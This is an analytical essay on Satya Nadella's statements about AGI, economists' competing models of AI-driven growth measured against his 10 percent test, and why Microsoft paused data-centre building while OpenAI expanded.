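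They disagreed about what each step is worth. Altman argued that the value of extra intelligence rises so fast that paying ten times as much for the next step can still be a bargain. Nadella wanted to see customers pay for the previous step first. He took this further in a December 2026 essay, reported in *Satya Nadella’s two frontiers of intelligence essay turns to AI costs* (Constantin, 2026), which drew on the economist George Stigler's 1961 argument that each further search for information brings a smaller return. Nadella wrote that the question is "how much intelligence the task is worth".

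Both could be right. A better model adds little to tasks that older ones already do well, such as summarizing a meeting, but it may do tasks that no model could do before, such as designing a drug. How much a company should build therefore depends on how much of its future business will come from tasks that AI can't do yet. OpenAI has to assume that a lot of it will, while Microsoft sells plenty of AI for work that existing models can handle.

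Nadella said in October 2025 that he and Altman both thought the term AGI had become "nonsensical" because people had redefined it so often, according to TBPN Digest's *Satya Nadella live on TBPN* (2025). He preferred to talk about "jagged" intelligence, which is excellent at some things and unreliable at others. He thought that raising reliability from 99 to 99.9 percent might take much longer than headline test results suggested.

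Altman had a reason to sound confident, since OpenAI was raising enormous sums. Nadella suggested as much in November, when Patel asked whether he believed the laboratories' forecasts of $100 billion in revenue by 2027 or 2028. He answered that a company raising money has to "put some numbers out there". He didn't say the forecasts were wrong, and he was pleased that someone was willing to take the risk.

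### Microsoft's superintelligence team

The same month, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, announced a superintelligence team. The October agreement had just freed Microsoft to pursue AGI without OpenAI. Nadella promised a "world-class" team with high ambitions, but said he didn't want to waste computing power repeating OpenAI's work while Microsoft could use OpenAI's models.

Microsoft's own text model entered a public ranking based on users' votes at about 13th place and had fallen to 36th by November. Microsoft had trained it on only about 15,000 chips. Nadella presented it as a small model built to prove that his researchers could do the work.

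In June 2026 Microsoft released seven new models of its own, which Nadella discussed in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*. Microsoft had built them from scratch, without training them on the outputs of other companies' models, although he said it also got some performance gains by using OpenAI's technology in a later step. The main attraction was that businesses could keep training the models on their own data. At the farm cooperative Land O'Lakes, he said, one model had matched the result of another about a hundred times its size.

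Nadella said these models already compete with the best general ones, but he didn't cite any test results. Cheap models that customers can adapt are useful products and suit Microsoft's business, but they aren't an obvious first step toward superintelligence. So far the team's work looks more like a way to reduce costs and dependence on OpenAI than an attempt to reach superintelligence first.

Suleyman himself sounds more like Altman. In a 2026 interview headlined *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he predicted that AI will be "basically the most valuable technology of all time". He said Microsoft therefore couldn't depend on another company for it forever, and that OpenAI's boardroom crisis had started Microsoft's move toward its own models. Microsoft's license to OpenAI's technology ends in 2032, and it would need a replacement by then whether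 or not superintelligence was near, so the existence of Suleyman's team doesn't show whether the company is acting on his expectations or Nadella's.

### What changed in 2026

Nadella began 2026 by warning about a bubble. Angelo (2026) reports in *Satya Nadella’s biggest AI bubble warning yet* that he also challenged large companies at Davos in January to reinvent the work of their office staff. He was repeating his February 2025 argument that AI matters only if businesses outside the technology industry use it well.

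By June Nadella was more worried about who would control AI. In an essay arguing that "a frontier without an ecosystem is not stable", he warned against a world where every company gives up value to "a few models that eat everything they see". Battelle Media's *Will AI Ever Become a True Platform?* (2026) quotes that warning. He wanted each company to build up "token capital", meaning AI capabilities that it owns and controls, as The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella warns of "a small number of AI systems"* explains.

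In November he told reporters that he was "AGI-pilled", slang for someone convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Slashdot's *Satya Nadella Says He's AGI-Pilled Now* (2026) reproduces much of The Verge's account. Nadella immediately qualified the phrase, saying that he meant it "at an economy level" and was thinking about how an economy would be organized around AGI. He then said that a model "has no limits" and could become a health-care company or a bank, or take over the government. He said "then it's over" if one company ended up with everything.

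A year earlier he had mentioned the same outcome, one company winning, mainly to explain why it was unlikely. He still treated it as preventable, but he no longer sounded sure that competition would prevent it.

He had also become more impressed by the technology. In an October interview described in Quasim (2026), *Microsoft CEO defends ‘superintelligence’ term, warns of AI security risks*, he said scaling laws had worked far better than he could have imagined in 2018. Alignment, getting AI systems to do what people intend, still seemed "elusive" to him. According to Constantin, he admitted the same month that he had been wrong to expect alignment to improve as models grew. In his December essay he wrote that AI was already capable enough for much everyday office work, but he still hadn't given a date for AGI.

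Nadella became more convinced about AI in 2026, but his views on spending barely changed. When Stratechery asked in June whether Microsoft had invested too little, he said "Not really". He described dividing computing power among cloud customers, Microsoft's own products and research. This was the same rule as in November 2025, except that the demand-led part was split in two. Microsoft was also turning away new AI laboratories that wanted to rent large numbers of chips, business he called "easy money". His views on AGI may have had less influence on Microsoft's spending than the attention to them suggests.

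### How much weight his statements deserve

Nadella makes these statements as the head of a public company, to customers and investors as well as podcast hosts, and many of the statements help Microsoft. In February 2025 the AGI clause also gave him a reason to dismiss AGI declarations. He became friendlier to the idea of AGI after April 2026, when most of the money stopped depending on the clause. This is consistent with the clause having been his main reason, but AI also improved enormously over the same period, which could have changed his mind too.

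His warnings about concentration are just as convenient. Microsoft sells the software and cloud services through which businesses use many different models, so it loses if one or two laboratories take all the profit. Unhyped AI's *Satya Nadella Has Seen That the Frontier Model Story Is Becoming Untenable* calls the June essay both a real warning and an argument for platforms. Ojha, in *Satya’s Convenient Truth*, makes a similar point but thinks Nadella is probably right. Nadella told customers in 2025 that no single model would win and in 2026 that one might, and both times he advised them to use a platform that offers several. Since his reasons were opposite and his advice was the same, the advice probably has more to do with what Microsoft sells than with either reason.

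In September 2026, Nadella backed deliberate pacing of AI development after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, according to Free Press Journal's *If The AI We Build Is Not Helping Humanity*. He also said that superintelligence was worth pursuing only if it helped humanity and stayed under human control, as Compton (2026) also reports in *Microsoft CEO says superintelligence must remain 'under human control'*. He may well mean it, but a slowdown at the frontier would also give Microsoft's own models time to catch up.

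Nadella's remarks are more informative when they did Microsoft no obvious good, as when he admitted that he had been wrong about alignment or agreed with Patel that 10 percent growth would justify far more spending. A private message is better evidence still. The interviewer in *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job* quotes the message, which came out at the trial of Musk's lawsuit and in which Nadella said he didn't want Microsoft to become Intel while OpenAI became Microsoft. Intel made the chips for personal computers, but Microsoft got much of the profit and power. Nadella was evidently worried that the company with the best model could come out ahead of the one that supplied its computing power, a much less comfortable view than the one he gave Patel in February 2025.

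## Economic growth as a test of AI, and what the figures say

Nadella gave three different numbers for his growth test and didn't say how long the growth would have to last. Economists also disagree widely about how AI will affect growth. A company could be very impressed by AI and still expect the economy to take decades to meet the test.

### What the test requires

In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected the world economy to grow by 3.1 percent that year and rich countries by 2.1 percent, according to 后 (2026), in *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃*. Small differences between growth rates become very large over time:

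| Growth per year | Time to double | Size after 20 years (today = 1) | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent | 35 years | 1.5 | Rich countries now |
| 3.1 percent | 23 years | 1.8 | The world in 2026 |
| 5 percent | 14 years | 2.7 | Nadella, for rich countries |
| 7 percent | 10 years | 3.9 | Nadella, in passing |
| 10 percent | 7 years | 6.7 | Nadella, for the world |
| 30 percent | 2.6 years | 190 | Usual threshold for "explosive" growth |

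In his February 2025 interview with Patel, Nadella said that rich countries grow at about 2 percent, which he thought was zero after inflation. He added that he wasn't an economist. The 2 percent is about right, but published growth rates normally already exclude inflation, so real growth is about 2 percent, not zero.

The test is much easier to pass if growth isn't adjusted for inflation. The IMF expected world prices to rise by 4.7 percent in 2026. Including inflation, the world economy was already growing by roughly 8 percent a year without an AI revolution.

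Nadella's figures for the world and for rich countries don't fit together very well either. The IMF's forecasts imply that rich countries make up about two fifths of the world economy by its measure. If they grew by 5 percent, the rest of the world would have to grow by about 13 percent for global growth to reach 10 percent. China grew by about 10 percent a year for three decades, but largely by adopting technology and methods that richer countries already had.

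The test also needs to exclude recoveries from recessions. The world economy grew by about 6 percent in 2021, roughly twice its usual rate, because it had shrunk by about 3 percent during the pandemic the year before. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) avoids this problem by comparing output with its highest level in any earlier year. Measured that way, growth in 2021 was about 3 percent. A workable version of Nadella's test would therefore require inflation-adjusted world output to exceed its previous peak by at least 10 percent in each of several consecutive years.

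His phrase "Industrial Revolution type of growth" is misleading if he meant the growth rate, because growth at that pace would be a slowdown for the United States today. Economic historians generally estimate that the British economy grew by only 1 to 2 percent a year between 1760 and 1830, and not much faster in the decades after that.

The comparison with the Industrial Revolution works better for the change in the growth rate. Erdil and Besiroglu say the Industrial Revolution sped up world growth by about a factor of ten. Another tenfold increase from today's rate would mean growth of about 30 percent. Nadella's 10 percent is far above anything Britain achieved, but it would only triple the current rate.

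### Why AI might add little to growth

The best-known low estimate comes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, uses a result called Hulten's theorem, which gives a simple formula for small improvements:

*gain in productivity = share of the economy's tasks that AI affects × average cost saving on those tasks*

Acemoglu started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks, weighted by their importance. He assumed that companies would find it profitable to use AI for only 23 percent of those within ten years, which leaves 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments with early AI assistants suggested savings of about 27 percent on labor, or about 14 percent of total costs. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a productivity gain of 0.66 percent over a whole decade. He then lowered this a little, because the experiments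 had used fairly easy tasks. Counting extra investment as well, he expected AI to raise US output by 1.1 to 1.6 percent in total over ten years, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*

The formula's estimate is only as reliable as these inputs. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of them and got a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, around ten times Acemoglu's estimate. Acemoglu's inputs are also based on AI that helped people write emails and answer customers, and AI could do far more by late 2026.

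A rich country that grew by 5 percent a year for ten years, instead of 2 percent, would end up about 34 percent richer. Leaving out extra investment, AI could produce that gain by cutting costs by two thirds on half of all tasks. Growth of 10 percent a year would require a gain of 113 percent, but the formula can't give more than 100 percent, even if AI made every task free. The formula works only for small changes, so we can't use this limit to judge whether 10 percent growth is possible.

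Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, takes powerful AI more seriously but still expects slow effects. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), he argues that production is full of "weak links", tasks that hold back everything else. People now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s, but they aren't 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide what to calculate. US income per person has grown by about 2 percent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

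Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) discusses what would happen if AI made all software free. Software is about 2 percent of the US economy, and people with unlimited free software would still need houses, food and nurses, so output would rise, but not by much.

How much it rises depends on how well tasks can stand in for each other, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. At zero, more of one task can't make up for a shortage of another at all. The result also depends on whether the people and machines that AI replaces find something else to do. This table shows the increase in output under a simple model in which all tasks are equally important and AI makes some of them free:

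| Share of work that AI makes free | Elasticity 0.2, replaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, replaced workers idle | Elasticity 0.5, replaced workers move to other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 percent (such as software) | 0.5 percent | 2 percent | 4 percent |
| 50 percent | 19 percent | 100 percent | 300 percent |
| 90 percent | 78 percent | 10 times as much output | 100 times as much output |

The first column shows the pessimists' result. Conversable Economist quotes an illustrative calculation by Jones in which AI replaces all cognitive labor, which makes up half of the inputs to production, and output rises by only 19 percent. Erdil and Besiroglu, who are optimists, use the last column, where automating 90 percent of tasks multiplies output by 100.

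Studies of the US economy mostly put the elasticity of substitution between machines and workers at 0.4 to 0.9, which supports the higher figures. But the elasticity between tasks could be lower, and nobody has measured it well. When machines improve, companies also move more tasks from people to machines, which makes machines and workers look easier to substitute for each other than the tasks are.

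AI's effect on annual growth depends as much on how quickly the gains arrive as on their total size. Quadrupling output over 30 years would add less than 5 percentage points a year to growth, so a rich country might not reach 10 percent annual growth even if AI could do half of all work for free.

### How growth could feed on itself

The case for much faster growth starts with labor, the one major input that a richer economy can't simply buy more of. A company that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than double the output. If AI can do the workers' jobs, the company can buy more labor as well as more machines.

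Suppose that $100 billion worth of machines and AI workers produces $60 billion of output a year, and their owners invest half of it in more of both. (These numbers are made up and ignore wear and tear.) After a year they have $130 billion worth, so output also rises by 30 percent, and it can keep rising at that rate each year without any new inventions.

Inventions would make growth even faster. A better chip design costs the same to develop whether a thousand factories use it or a million, so doubling every input, including research, can more than double output. But good ideas get harder to find, which weakens this effect. Using estimates of how quickly that happens in the US, Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would keep accelerating as long as doubling all the machines and AI workers raised output by at least about 60 percent.

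They also work out how cheap AI workers would have to be for explosive growth without any new inventions:

*cost of one AI worker ≤ (share of output saved)^(10/7) × $150,000*

If the economy saves 20 percent of its output, a fairly normal rate, the limit is about $15,000 per AI worker. Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate of the cost was also about $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a best guess at how much computing the human brain does. But that guess is very uncertain. If the brain does ten times as much, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. Chips have become cheaper since 2023, but the estimate leaves out robots, which an AI worker needs for any physical job.

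Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about 50%. They considered regulation unlikely to prevent it, because the rewards for using AI would be large. They also thought that people who expect shortages of land or energy to stop it hadn't convincingly shown how much growth those shortages would allow. But they listed regulation and shortages among the reasons not to be confident.

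GATE, the Epoch AI model with the $25 trillion investment figure, simulates this feedback across the whole world economy. *GATE* (2025) explains that investment buys computing power and better algorithms, these let AI do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. The model includes bottlenecks between tasks and added costs for expanding quickly. Even so, Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth passes 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks. When they added cautious investors and workers who couldn't change jobs, growth was still 12 percent once AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

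GATE's default settings give economic growth of 23 percent in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves call extremely unlikely, while the IMF expects 3.4 percent. The model's figure is so high partly because it counts a task as automated once AI can do it, whereas real companies have to buy the AI, reorganize around it and accept the legal risk. The model also assumes that AI without a body can replace people at every task, as Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges. But it leaves out progress in other technologies, which would make growth faster.

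*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) is the most detailed reply from the other side. It estimates that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, the country would have lost 87 percent of its later growth in total factor productivity, the growth that extra workers and equipment don't explain. Automation has therefore been the main source of this growth for decades, without making it accelerate.

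Jones and Tonetti's model has the same feedback loop as the optimists' models, but much stronger bottlenecks. In their model, US growth reaches only 2.5 percent by 2075 if AI continues the historical pattern. If the whole economy starts to automate as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes around 2060, but only once machines have taken over the last difficult tasks.

Their numbers are less solid than the equations suggest. They call the numbers preliminary, and they used ChatGPT to identify which tasks businesses had automated each year, a step they describe as a "heroic measurement". *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (Coey, 2026) discusses an earlier version, in which output was only 4 percent higher by 2040 and might explode some time after 2100.

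Jones's critics think even his fast scenario is too slow. In that scenario, growth reaches 13 percent by 2040. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent by then, because he expects automation to come sooner. But even 13 percent would pass Nadella's test, although Jones's model is designed around bottlenecks. The research organization RAND has an estimate between the extremes, in which letting AI agents act on their own adds 3.8 percentage points to annual growth until 2045, compared with using AI only as a tool.

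The two camps also disagree about whether the economy would pass the test before or after AGI. In GATE, growth passes 10 percent when AI can do less than half of all tasks, well short of what most people mean by AGI. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI could do most work for years while growth stayed low. If their model is right, slow growth isn't evidence that AGI is far away.

Nadella's benchmark is therefore much closer to the optimists' predictions than to Acemoglu's. He has hoped that AI will pass it within 20 or 25 years, and if he also expects this, he expects far more from AI than most economists do.

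### Growth and productivity in 2026

The US economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent from July to September 2026 (Brown, 2026, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*). That is close to Nadella's 5 percent for rich countries, but it is a single quarter's growth of 1.1 percent scaled up to a year. The annual rate had been 2.2 percent in the previous quarter and 0.2 percent at the end of 2025, and the IMF expected growth of 2.3 percent for all of 2026.

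Productivity is a better measure of the effects of using AI. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range for the past two years and close to the average since 1947, which is about 2 percent a year. So far, the figure shows no sign of anything like an industrial revolution.

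World growth is expected to slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026, even though AI has improved enormously. This doesn't mean that AI is slowing the economy, because the conflict in the Middle East has raised energy prices. A war can easily hide an effect of half a percentage point, though not growth of 10 percent. Setting the test at 10 percent therefore avoids this problem, but it also misses the smaller effects that would presumably come first.

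### Growth from building data centers

Some of the American growth comes from building AI, whether or not anyone benefits from using it. Wiseman (2026) reports in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* that, in the government's first estimate for the quarter, business investment rose at an annual rate of 12.7 percent and investment in computers and similar equipment at 37.4 percent. Consumer spending rose by 3.8 percent.

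Economic output includes new buildings and equipment in the year companies install them, even if they later go unused. Suppose an economy produces $30 trillion a year and its companies raise spending on data centers from $400 billion to $700 billion. If they buy everything domestically, the increase adds 1 percentage point to growth. If they import half, which is plausible because most advanced chips come from Asia, it adds half a point.

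The next year, the companies have to spend even more to add anything to growth. If they spend $700 billion again, the spending adds nothing to growth, and if they go back to $400 billion, growth falls by half a point. After that, only using the data centers can keep raising output. The IMF made the same distinction in October, saying AI had raised demand so far but leaving open whether it would raise productivity.

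This makes the test slightly circular as a guide to investment. Patel asked why Microsoft wasn't spending $800 billion instead of $80 billion. The extra $720 billion is about 0.7 percent of the world economy. If the workers and materials would otherwise have gone unused, spending that money would itself have raised world growth by 0.7 points for a year. That wouldn't have been enough to bring growth to 10 percent, but a smaller increase caused by the spending could be mistaken for proof that AI was paying off.

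Growth is also hard to measure. The government raised its estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent within a month. IANS's *US revises third-quarter growth up to 4.3 pc* (2026) reports that software accounted for much of the increase in the investment figures, mainly because of new data on software prices. If software is cheaper than statisticians thought, the same spending counts as more software. AI could make such errors larger, because it is hard to tell how much cheaper a service has become when the service is also changing quickly.

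### Capability without growth

In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about prime numbers that mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859. The proof was a major intellectual achievement, but it added almost nothing to measured output, because anyone can read it for free and anything people build with it may take decades to arrive.

Most of the economy doesn't depend on solving hard mathematics problems. An AI that can solve them but can't repair a roof removes a bottleneck only in a very small industry. Output figures also miss some benefits completely. Conversable Economist suggests that AI's largest benefit could be decades of extra healthy life, and measured growth wouldn't capture most of its value to people.

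Programming is a fairer test, since companies have used AI for it more than for almost anything else. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Downloads didn't rise to match, so most of the increase in coding didn't lead to people using more software.

An invented example shows how this could happen. Suppose a software release takes 100 hours, of which 36 go to writing code and 64 to deciding what to build, checking it and getting approval. If AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast, the coding takes 13 hours instead of 36. The other work still takes 64, so the total is 77 hours, and the team can release 30 percent more software in the same time. Even if AI wrote the code instantly, the team could release only 56 percent more.

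The real causes may be different. Programmers might have used AI to write longer code or to try more ideas they then abandoned, and companies may be making each release larger instead of releasing more often. AI can also check code and help plan it, so the other 64 hours will eventually change. But more releases don't help much if users don't want them, and AI can't easily give people more time to try new apps.

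The effect on the whole economy is even smaller. If software is about 2 percent of the economy and companies produce 30 percent more of it at the same prices, total output gets a one-time increase of 0.6 percent. Faster programming would have to speed up many other industries to come close to meeting Nadella's test.

### What the test is good for

The strongest argument for the growth test is that it is hard to cheat. A laboratory can train a model to do well on a particular benchmark, or choose a definition of AGI that its model already meets, but it can't make the world economy grow by 10 percent a year just by claiming success. Government statisticians publish the growth figures, and they have no stake in any one company. The figures are imperfect, but no plausible error is large enough to make 3 percent growth look like 10 percent. High growth would also mean that people all over the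 world were getting things they wanted.

If growth reached 10 percent and stayed there for several years, it would be very hard to argue that AI hadn't changed the economy. We could conclude much less from low growth, because growth could stay low if AI is weak, if companies are slow to adopt it, if governments restrict it or if a few tasks still need people. Nadella's remark about benchmark hacking is a fair criticism of laboratories that declare AGI based on test results, but low growth doesn't prove them wrong.

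Economic growth is also a delayed measure of AI's impact, as Nadella's remark to Patel about the Industrial Revolution's 70-year delay implies. A company that waited for high growth before building data centers would open them about two years after they were needed. This may be why Nadella uses revenue to decide how much to spend.

For safety policy, the delay is a much bigger problem, because someone could do serious harm with an AI system before it transforms the economy. A government that waited for 10 percent growth before acting could be decades too late. Jones argues that weak links may even bring the dangers forward while they delay the benefits. AI has to get past nearly every bottleneck to speed up growth, but an attacker has to break only one link, for example by hacking the financial system or a virology laboratory.

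Nadella proposed the test as a check on claims about AGI and didn't suggest that governments should wait for it. Jones doesn't think they should. In a February 2026 talk with the same title as his essay, he said it was easy to justify spending about $100 billion, a third of a percent of US output, on AI safety, even though he expects any acceleration in growth to be slow.

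## Whether the gap between the two firms reflects different expectations

Microsoft cut back on future data centers while OpenAI was signing contracts for as many as it could get. Two companies with the same forecast can sensibly build very different amounts, so this gap doesn't necessarily mean that OpenAI's executives expected AGI soon and Microsoft's didn't, though that is the easiest explanation. Both Nadella and his critics have given other reasons for the pause.

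### Same forecast, different capacity

Economists have a standard rule for how much to build when demand is uncertain. They call it the newsvendor rule, after the problem of how many papers to buy each morning. A company should keep adding capacity until:

*chance that demand fits within its capacity = u / (u + o)*

Here *u* is the profit the company loses on each gigawatt of demand it can't meet, and *o* is what it loses on each gigawatt that sits idle.

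Suppose two companies both think demand for their computing power is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 14 gigawatts. For the first, a missing gigawatt costs as much as an idle one (u = o), so it should build until it has a 50 percent chance of having enough, which means 9 gigawatts. For the second, a missing gigawatt costs four times as much as an idle one (u = 4o), so it should build until that chance is 80 percent, which means 12 gigawatts. Another gigawatt wouldn't be worth adding, because it would have a 20 percent chance of earning 4 and an 80 percent chance of losing 1.

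| Demand the company expects | Cost of a missing gigawatt | Best capacity |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 14 GW | Same as an idle one | 9 GW |
| 4 to 14 GW | Four times an idle one | 12 GW |
| 7 to 17 GW | Same as an idle one | 12 GW |
| 7 to 17 GW | A quarter of an idle one | 9 GW |

These numbers are invented and aren't estimates for Microsoft or OpenAI. The company in the last row expects 3 gigawatts more demand than the one in the second row but builds 3 gigawatts less. So an outsider who knows only that one company built 9 gigawatts and another built 12 can't tell which is more optimistic.

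Greater uncertainty about AI can also push companies in opposite directions. If the range of possible demand widens from 4–14 gigawatts to 0–18, the average stays at 9. But a company that loses four times as much from a shortage as from idle capacity should now build 14.4 gigawatts instead of 12, while one that loses four times as much from idle capacity should build 3.6 instead of 6.

Microsoft probably has more reason to be cautious than OpenAI. It can cover part of a shortage by renting from neoclouds, but it would have to pay for idle buildings itself. OpenAI needs computing power for nearly everything it sells, and a customer it can't serve may go to Anthropic or Google. If OpenAI ends up with too much capacity, its suppliers may have to absorb part of the loss.

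The rule assumes a company can't influence demand, which isn't quite true of AI. If OpenAI uses an extra gigawatt to train a better model, the model may attract new customers. Being a gigawatt short therefore costs OpenAI even more than it costs a company that mostly runs other people's models. The rule also assumes a company decides only once how much to build, but it can build in stages and see what happens before building more.

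### Nadella's reasons for the pause

In a November 2025 interview, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis asked Nadella why Microsoft had stopped work on some of its sites. Nadella said Microsoft still wanted to build, but he wanted different kinds of data centers, in different places and at different times.

Nadella didn't want Microsoft to be "a hoster for one company", with most of its business coming from a single customer. He said a supplier that dependent ought to be part of the same company as its customer, and OpenAI was going to be independent. He expected that any company using enough computing power, including Meta, would eventually run its own data centers. Renting bare chips to five big customers, he said, was "not a Microsoft business". Microsoft expects much of its profit to come from storage, databases and other services that businesses use alongside AI chips.

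Nadella also worried about buying too much of one generation of chips. Nvidia had started releasing new ones faster, and he didn't want to be stuck with four or five years of depreciation (the yearly loss of value in a company's accounts) on a single generation. He preferred to buy some of each, so that Microsoft would have a balanced mix after five years. Newer chips also place different demands on the buildings, because they need far more power per cabinet and different cooling.

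In an invented example, a company can buy $5 billion of chips now or wait a year for a generation that does 50 percent more work for the same money. Waiting would cut the cost of the same computing power to about $3.3 billion, a saving of $1.7 billion. But if customers are ready now, the chips might earn $2 billion in that first year after running costs, which makes buying now better by about $300 million. If there is only a 50 percent chance that customers are ready, expected earnings fall to $1 billion and waiting is better by about $700 million. Buying now would also add $1 billion of depreciation to the company's first-year accounts, whether or not anyone used the chips.

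In this example, buying early makes sense only if the chance of having customers is above about 83 percent. Nadella's point about chip generations is therefore partly about demand, because a company with a queue of paying customers can afford to buy chips that will soon be out of date.

Nadella's third concern was location. Microsoft has promised to keep European customers' data within the EU, so it can't simply send their requests to Texas. Dylan Patel objected that location matters less as AI takes on tasks that last for hours, because a few milliseconds of delay hardly matter in such tasks. Nadella called this a good question, but said that data laws still apply to slow tasks and that storage often has to be near the chips.

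Azure was going to run models from many companies. Nadella wanted a "fungible" fleet of data centers that could switch between models and between training and serving customers.

Dylan Patel then asked why Microsoft hadn't built the missing 3.5 gigawatts anyway and used them for Azure, Microsoft 365 and its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The question was hard for Nadella because not wanting to depend on OpenAI is a reason to sell the capacity to someone else, not to leave it unbuilt during a shortage. He answered that he might want that capacity in the United Arab Emirates, India or Europe, and spread over 2027 and 2028.

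Nadella had given at least some of these reasons before the pause was publicized. On an October 2024 earnings call, quoted by Lockwood, he said that selling raw chips to other companies for training was "a business we turn away". He saw an "adverse selection problem" in which many of the buyers were technology companies spending venture capital. In Patel's February 2025 interview, he said that one data center in Texas couldn't serve the world. But both statements came after Microsoft had stopped leasing.

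### SemiAnalysis's criticism

Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe Microsoft as too slow for OpenAI, too worried about its returns and wrong about demand. Early in 2024 there were rumors that Microsoft would build a $100 billion supercomputer for OpenAI, called Stargate. SemiAnalysis believes it was meant for the Wisconsin campus. The first Stargate contract went to Oracle instead, for the site in Abilene, Texas.

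Oracle broke ground at Abilene in May 2024 and was running part of the site 16 months later, while Microsoft's older Wisconsin project had yet to open. SemiAnalysis expected Abilene to pass a gigawatt a year before the Wisconsin expansion could get full power. OpenAI wanted capacity as soon as possible, so by this account it had to look beyond Microsoft. But Microsoft wasn't slow at every stage. Nadella told Patel that the company needed only about 90 days at its Atlanta site to go from receiving equipment to running real work.

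SemiAnalysis counted over $420 billion of Oracle contracts with OpenAI, worth about $30 billion of gross profit a year. That would have raised Microsoft's fiscal 2025 gross profit by about 15 percent, although SemiAnalysis gives the increase as over 18 percent. But SemiAnalysis also estimates that Oracle earns only about 20 percent a year on the money it invests in AI, compared with 35 to 40 percent for Microsoft as a whole.

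A lower return doesn't justify refusing the work. If Microsoft can raise money at 8 percent, for example, a project that returns 20 percent benefits its shareholders even if it lowers the company's average return. Microsoft had better reasons to hesitate, since it was short of power and buildings and OpenAI might not be able to pay. But SemiAnalysis found that, excluding OpenAI's revenue-share payments, Microsoft's own AI business earned little more than Oracle's, so its other AI work may not have been a much better use of the buildings.

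SemiAnalysis also says that Microsoft badly underestimated demand from companies other than OpenAI, such as Meta. Microsoft hadn't won many of the smaller AI companies either. SemiAnalysis interviewed more than 140 buyers of computing power and found that Azure wasn't a significant supplier of ready-to-use AI clusters. SemiAnalysis's own tests of Azure found problems with reliability and ease of use. This weakens Nadella's argument that Microsoft gave up some of OpenAI's business to serve a wide range of customers, since many of those customers were going elsewhere.

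The article's claim that Microsoft gave up sites because of "a lack of belief in AI" is less well supported. SemiAnalysis makes the claim right after listing the abandoned sites and gives no separate evidence of what executives believed. Later in the article, it also views Nadella's strategy more favorably, saying that a flexible fleet could earn higher returns than competitors' fleets if large businesses adopt AI widely and buy other Azure services along with it.

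### Checking the explanations against the record

Each explanation implies that Microsoft should have cut some things and kept others:

| Explanation | What Microsoft should have done |
|---|---|
| Executives expected AGI later | Cut chips before land and buildings, and resumed once they expected AGI sooner |
| Demand was weak | Had spare capacity, or at least expected to |
| Microsoft relied too much on one customer | Turned down OpenAI's extra work but kept building for others |
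| New chips were coming | Delayed buildings and cooling until the designs were ready |
| The sites were in the wrong places | Cut remote sites and kept those near foreign customers |
| Microsoft built too slowly | Leased more from landlords who could build faster |
| Microsoft had more to lose | Waited for others to take on more of the risk |

A company that expects AGI around 2040 should cut chip purchases first, since land, power connections and buildings could still be useful by then. Microsoft did nearly the opposite during the pause, when it kept buying chips and froze construction.

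The two Patel interviews provide the strongest test of this explanation. If low expectations had caused the pause, Microsoft's expectations should have risen before it started building again. In November 2025, Nadella said Microsoft was doing "a lot more starts", but his stated view of AI had barely changed since February. In both interviews he judged AI by economic growth, thought companies would need time to reorganize around it, expected many models to compete and gave no date for AGI.

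Nadella's view of growth stayed much the same into 2026. *Nadella sets a condition for the AI boom on CNN* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in July he still said AI had to raise economic output or things would end badly. The same month, *Microsoft's AI buildout* (Hess, 2026) put the number of new data centers at 88. So something other than his view of AI must have restarted construction, most likely the shortage, which lasted much longer than Microsoft had forecast.

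The test doesn't completely rule out expectations. A view that stays the same could explain why Microsoft based its decisions on near-term demand, even though it can't explain why the company stopped and then started again. An executive who was sure of AGI by 2028 would probably have kept the sites through a year of doubtful forecasts. Nadella's patience about AGI may have made the pause possible without causing it. The test also relies on his public statements, while Bloomberg reported that it was Hood who slowed the spending.

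In 2024, Microsoft may well have expected weak demand, but the demand that arrived was strong enough that competitors quickly took the sites it dropped and Microsoft ran short of capacity. The Decoder, summarizing SemiAnalysis's April 2025 report, says that Microsoft's own AI products were selling less than it had expected and that orders from businesses also looked disappointing. Microsoft may have judged the whole market by its own slow sales. Too low a forecast would explain both the pause and the later rush for capacity, and an executive can underestimate demand for 2026 without having any opinion about AGI.

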